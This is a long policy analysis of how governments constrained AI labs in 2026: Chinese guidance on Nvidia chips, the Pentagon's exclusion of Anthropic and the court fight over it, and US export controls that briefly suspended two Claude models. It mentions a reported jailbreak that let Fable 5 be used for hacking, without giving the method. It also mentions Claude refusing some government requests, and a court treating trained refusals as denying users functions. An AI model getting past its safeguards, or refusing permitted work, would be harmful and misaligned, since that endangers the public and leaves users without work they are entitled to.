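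Nearly all of this account, including the officials' request and the failed runs, comes from anonymous sources. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) mentions three such sources. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis also wrote that Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, but this strengthens the account only if SemiAnalysis had different sources.

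The two summaries differ on when officials intervened. TrendForce says they made the request after R1's release, whereas SiliconANGLE says they made it after Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025. If the earlier date is right, Beijing steered DeepSeek away from chips it could still buy. If the later date is right, Washington had already cut off the supply, and DeepSeek might have tried Ascend without being asked. It would also have had only a few weeks to switch before the May target.

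News outlets also gave other explanations for the delay. Reuters reported in June 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance, and the Chinese outlet Mydrivers blamed poor training data and a severe shortage of high-end chips. These explanations are compatible with the Ascend one, since failed training runs would use up time that DeepSeek needed to improve the model. The attempt to use Ascend probably delayed the lab by weeks or months, but there isn't enough evidence to blame it for the whole delay. The setback was smaller for China as a whole than for DeepSeek, because other Chinese labs kept releasing models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 that July.

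### Beijing's guidance on Nvidia chips

Each time Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing restricted purchases itself.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Bans sales of the H20 | Around this time or earlier, urges DeepSeek to use Ascend |
| Summer 2025 | Allows the H20 again | In August, summons Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others to justify their H20 purchases |
| Early 2026 | Opens the way for exports of the more powerful H200, and later approves ten buyers | Restricts purchases of the H200 |
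| July 2026 | No major change | Tells Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may buy limited numbers |
| November 2026 | Restricts the use of data centres abroad by Chinese companies | Still withholds approval for large-scale imports |

Under the July concession, companies had to state how many chips they wanted, why they wanted them, and why a Chinese chip would not do, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Total approvals might stay below 200,000, the same article reports. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the policy as a compromise that would temporarily relieve the training bottleneck while domestic chipmakers caught up.

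Large-scale imports had still not begun by early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The current rule appears to be that a company may ask for a limited number of H200s for training, should use Chinese chips for inference where it can, and cannot count on approval for a large order. These terms come from anonymous sources, and the ministries responsible did not respond to Reuters.

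On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, which at $25,000 a chip is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either the figure of 600,000 for the stockpile is too high, or the stockpile includes chips from other quarters or chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales.

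### How the labs responded

Companies have looked for other ways to get Nvidia hardware. Small quantities of H200s have entered the mainland through intermediaries. By late October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that comply with American rules. The combined list price of these orders was above $35 billion.

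The largest alternative has been to rent computers abroad. Beijing's guidance applies to chips that enter the mainland, so a lab can train a model in a foreign data centre without importing anything. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is the usual unit for comparing chips.

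Labs have also adapted their models to weaker chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 3 percent of them at a time, and Meituan divided the training work in six ways to compensate for slow processors with little memory. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

### Does a short-term loss buy independence?

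The strongest evidence for Beijing's strategy comes from DeepSeek, the lab it appears to have hurt. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in a two-hour sample, the typical request received its first token within 277 milliseconds, although requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The system had already processed and cached most of that input, which reduced the delay.

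Labs still need more chips to do the same work if they use Chinese ones. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) puts the throughput of Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 33 percent of a competitor's chip when reading input and 42 percent when generating output. At those rates, a lab would need about three Huawei chips to match one of the competitor's for the first task and between two and three for the second, which is workable if it can get enough chips.

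DeepSeek's announcement was about inference, whereas R2's reported problems were in training. DeepSeek may have used Ascend for part of V4's training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. LongCat is better evidence that large training runs are possible on Chinese hardware. Meituan reported completing the whole run without returning to an earlier version. In independent tests, the finished model performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. In 2025 the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta said training leading models on Huawei chips was "a matter of time". LongCat suggests he was right about the direction, but the timing is still uncertain.

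Close cooperation between labs and chipmakers could speed up progress. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, observe that Huawei needs a frontier lab to prove its chips, while DeepSeek needs computing power it cannot buy elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel", in which labs expose faults, Huawei fixes them, and better chips help the labs build better models. But American controls would push labs towards Huawei even if Beijing did nothing, so Beijing's guidance deserves only some of the credit. The labs may also be more willing than the word "guidance" suggests. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网 that working closely with domestic chipmakers was one of its priorities this year.

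Beijing's strategy gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei's main problem is that it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an advanced chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Only 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign stock or smuggling. Keeping H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse does not produce more memory. It may reassure investors that Chinese chipmakers will have buyers later, and it leads labs to use Huawei's software more, but they could provide much of that use by running their models on Ascend while training them on Nvidia chips. The terms reported in July would have allowed this, so the later refusal to approve large imports is harder to justify than the guidance itself.

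### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI's full report puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000. 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Huawei would have to deliver chips faster in the second half to reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the year.

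Individual data centres show a similar imbalance. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

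Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls, which keep it from the best manufacturing technology. Huawei's Horinger data centre is poor evidence about Beijing's guidance, because the company would fill it with Huawei chips under any policy.

### Two governments, one shortage

Beijing's guidance deprives Chinese labs of chips they would have under Washington's rules alone. The stockpile in Hong Kong gives a rough idea of how many. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but more memory, so 600,000 of them would equal about seven Horingers, or two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. That is an enormous loss for a Chinese lab, but it is under 3 percent of what Nvidia will produce this year, so admitting those chips would have done little to close the overall gap with the United States.

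The loss could be larger if the guidance also discouraged orders. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. They used the figure to argue against American sales, and Washington might never have licensed so many. Most of the remaining shortage is due to American controls, which block Nvidia's newer chips and hold back Huawei's production. China's foreign ministry blames Washington alone. In Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson objects to American restrictions on Chinese institutions but does not mention the chips Beijing itself was keeping out.

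In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from renting computing power in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent there. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with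 an exception for qualifying American companies. Separately, Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) describes how Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents predates the new American rule and is now probably too high. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and cites export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed does not list Beijing's guidance, but the American rule makes that guidance more harmful to the labs. While labs could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Beijing's refusal to let them import H200s was partly an inconvenience. If Washington enforces its rule, the chips in Hong Kong will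 be among the few large supplies of Nvidia hardware left to the labs, and Beijing will be blocking their import.

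## Government custom: the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government can hurt a lab by refusing to buy from it, and much more by stopping others from buying. The Trump administration did both to Anthropic in early 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, designated the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The dispute began over two limits on how the military could use Claude. By the autumn, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted lawfully.

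### From contract to designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, has the fullest account of the relationship. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By then the military was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

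Claude Gov came with looser terms than the commercial product. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used the model.

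In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every limit and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording for three months. Meanwhile, on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

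Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

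On the afternoon of February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, by the beginning of September.

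### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Claude in an operation. A commander who plans around a model needs to know it will do what he asks, and two incidents had given officials doubts. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

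Officials also objected on principle to a private company holding a veto over how the military fights. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses, the armed forces are left uncertain about what they can do.

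Anthropic agreed that military decisions belonged to the government, but said it knew how its own models fail. It thought Claude was too unreliable to choose targets, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to learn things about Americans that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to follow the law gave less protection than it appeared to. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. He also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

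The immediate stakes were small if both sides meant what they said. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked anything the Pentagon planned to do. The disagreement was mostly about who would decide how the models could be used later, when the plans, the law and the models might have changed.

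### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
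| What the law protects | National security systems | A broader range of information technology |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside on August 27 | Designation upheld on September 25 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

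### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and made her decision final in August. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and defended them in months of polite emails. She reasoned that if stubbornness about a contract were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the law would hardly restrict the secretary.

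The government failed to support its technical case during the lawsuit. Its only analysis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's staff testified that this was impossible, because the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and an installed model does not change on its own. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before the military uses it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead argued more narrowly that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

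That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors, and in his memorandum Michael blamed the loss of trust largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She cited the timing, a day after Amodei's public refusal, and the officials' remarks about arrogance and ideology. She also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the situation was not urgent.

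The Pentagon had also departed from its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that risk was real, no contract wording would have made Claude safe to buy, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's email.

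Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Hegseth's order to contractors was the easiest issue to decide, because the government admitted that no law authorised it.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

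The D.C. Circuit issued the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product in a way that denies users some of its functions, whatever that person's motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals had stopped government users more than once. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

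Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not change the majority's view. The Pentagon could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber", as the majority put it, and would need newer versions of any model it relied on. Because Anthropic shapes each version through training, it could create a risk in the next one even without access to installed models. The majority also thought that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to less intrusive measures, given the delay and expense of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude.

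The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It held that the need for speed justified excluding Anthropic before hearing its objections. The Pentagon had sent its evidence on March 19, and Hegseth considered the company's response before refusing on June 3 to change his decision. The majority therefore concluded that any mistake about advance notice had done no harm.

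Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" more narrowly than the majority because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view it covers only deliberate acts of subversion and deception, which excludes a contractor that is honest about its limits and openly enforces them. She added that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Republican presidents appointed all three judges. Trump appointed the two in the majority, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted in April, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

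### What divides the two rulings

The majority's definition is so broad that nearly any AI supplier could qualify as a risk. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Claude's refusal to help anyone make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, also denies users a function. A supplier's main protection would be the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which the majority applied leniently.

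Henderson's reading also has a drawback. A model that openly refuses a task can ruin an operation as thoroughly as a sabotaged one, and the Pentagon could not use section 4713 to keep such a model out of its contractors' systems. But the Pentagon could still use its ordinary purchasing powers to cancel contracts and write requirements into new ones, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers that the government has barred. Since the Pentagon had these alternatives, Henderson's narrower reading seems better. Frazier (2026) also supports it in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

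The differences between the two laws explain only part of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so both statutory interpretations could be right. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same memorandum and negotiations. This may be partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin's case included the president's and Hegseth's openly hostile posts and a boycott that went far beyond military supplies. The appeals court was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which is easier to explain by a failed negotiation.

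On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force unless the court reverses this ruling too.

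### What Anthropic stood to lose

Nearly all of the revenue Anthropic expected to lose came from customers other than the Pentagon. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon would fall by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the agreement's maximum annual value.

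More than a hundred businesses soon contacted Anthropic with questions and fears about the government's actions, and investors raised similar concerns. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their relationships with the company. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members were losing contracts and might have to rebuild products that used Claude.

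The designation's legal reach was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court during the dispute over the injunction that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They also said that under section 3252 contractors could use it, with a general licence, to write software for a military system. But Hegseth never withdrew his public order, and the Pentagon could quietly stop hiring contractors that ignored it, so a cautious company still had good reason to avoid Claude.

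Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. They cited news reports from April and June of its growing revenue and noted that investors valued it more highly than before. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended the broadest measures. The growth shows that Anthropic could expand while the section 4713 designation remained in force, but it doesn't show how much faster the company might have grown without the dispute.

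Anthropic's own figures are also uncertain. Its estimate to Lin's court was a forecast made while it was trying to win its case, and assumed that the whole boycott would take effect. By September, the company was saying that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before its planned share offering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had blocked the boycott after only four weeks, so a loss that large would mean that many customers stayed away even after her ruling.

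### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using it. Office workers can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but contractors may have built a military system's software around one model, and the replacement has to pass security and performance tests. Vetting a newcomer can take 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, although a rival that already had clearance could start much sooner.

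According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude during a transition of up to six months while banning its contractors from using it. This was a strange risk to take during a war if officials really feared sabotage, though they could answer that removing a working system overnight would have been more dangerous.

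The Pentagon had other American suppliers. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the deal's usage terms as "safety theater" in a staff memo. Military business therefore moved from Anthropic to its domestic competitors.

It is less clear how quickly the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation and began removing the model. But government lawyers told Lin's court in the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. The two statements may refer to different contracts, or the Pentagon may have moved more slowly than its orders suggested.

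### A government that disagreed with itself

On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". News reports around that time said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

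The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while other parts of the department were under orders to remove the company's products. Lin said the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. A likely explanation is that agencies responsible for cyber defence wanted the best tool available and did not share Hegseth's fears about its maker.

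Civilian departments also varied in how fully they carried out the president's order. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Offices at the Commerce Department removed Claude from their systems in March, but Lin found no proof that Commerce had made a final decision to end the relationship. She said the same of NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and two other agencies. The Pentagon's leadership was less flexible. Hegseth still stood by the designation in June, two months after the White House talks, and the department kept defending it in both courts.

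### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic lost military business and spent much of the year in court, but its models did not fall behind. Claude had the highest score in the October comparison described earlier and led again on another index in December. The Pentagon agreement was a small part of the revenue and investment that fund the company's research. The boycott by every military contractor could have done far more harm, and might have slowed the lab if the court had not intervened so early.

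Excluding Anthropic meant the military had to replace a model that its own secretary had praised. It gained suppliers willing to accept its terms, which matters if officials expect to argue with a lab about an operation already under way. But a new contract does not remove the technical risk that the majority described, because other labs' models also refuse some requests and their makers also change how they behave with each new version.

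The immediate effect within the United States was to shift work from Anthropic to American competitors that were ready to take it over. The longer-term harm depends on whether other companies become less willing to supply the military or to say openly what their models cannot safely do. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. This matters for military capability because the Pentagon needs its suppliers to report a model's weaknesses before it relies on the model in combat.

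## Licences: state limits on whom a lab may serve abroad

A lab that loses government contracts can still sell to everyone else, but a lab that needs an export licence can lose nearly all its foreign customers, because it may not serve them until an official agrees. In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon's designation, the US Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide for 18 days. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover its own labs' most advanced models.

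### When using a model counts as an export

American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, a company may need a licence to send a controlled technology abroad or share it at home. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency, because people can take home what they learn. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners.

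How well these rules fit an AI model depends on what the foreigner receives. They apply most clearly to the model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But people who use a closed model online never receive its weights, which stay on the lab's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some of the model's answers might still count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. It is much less clear that remote use of a model is an export regardless of what the user asks.

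Commerce can require licences through a general rule or a private letter. A general rule is public and applies to every company whose product fits its description. The Biden administration issued one in January 2025 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what export controls on AI mean for countries without a frontier lab.

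An "is-informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company and takes effect at once. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials can use a letter to act within hours in an emergency, but other companies cannot learn from it how to avoid one.

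### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

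Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy cites Politico's account of about 24 hours of tense calls between Amodei and senior officials. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

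Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

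The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A lasting ban like this would also make it much harder for American labs to hire foreign talent.

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos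 5 but still required a licence for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing and research.

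### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the government's case in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the model or withdraw it. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

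Officials had good reason to be cautious. Anthropic had said that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, so only the safeguards protected the public from a capability the company itself considered hazardous. An attack on a hospital or power grid can do permanent harm, whereas a company can usually recover from two weeks of lost sales. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

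Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and some of its own older and weaker models, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

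If weaker models that stayed on sale could do the same things, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. The order would make more sense if officials expected someone to extend the technique to more dangerous tasks, but the government has not published an assessment of that risk. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, handles such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company is not a neutral source, but its account of the jailbreak is more convincing on the public evidence.

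The government has a better argument about who should decide. A lab that has just launched its most valuable product has a strong incentive to see a new jailbreak as minor. Amodei himself had written days earlier that the government should have the power to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, though he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

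Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. But Lutnick used a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, which the firm calls unprecedented. Four members of Congress, two from each party, put twelve questions to Commerce in a letter of June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*,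 2026). They asked whether other models have the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

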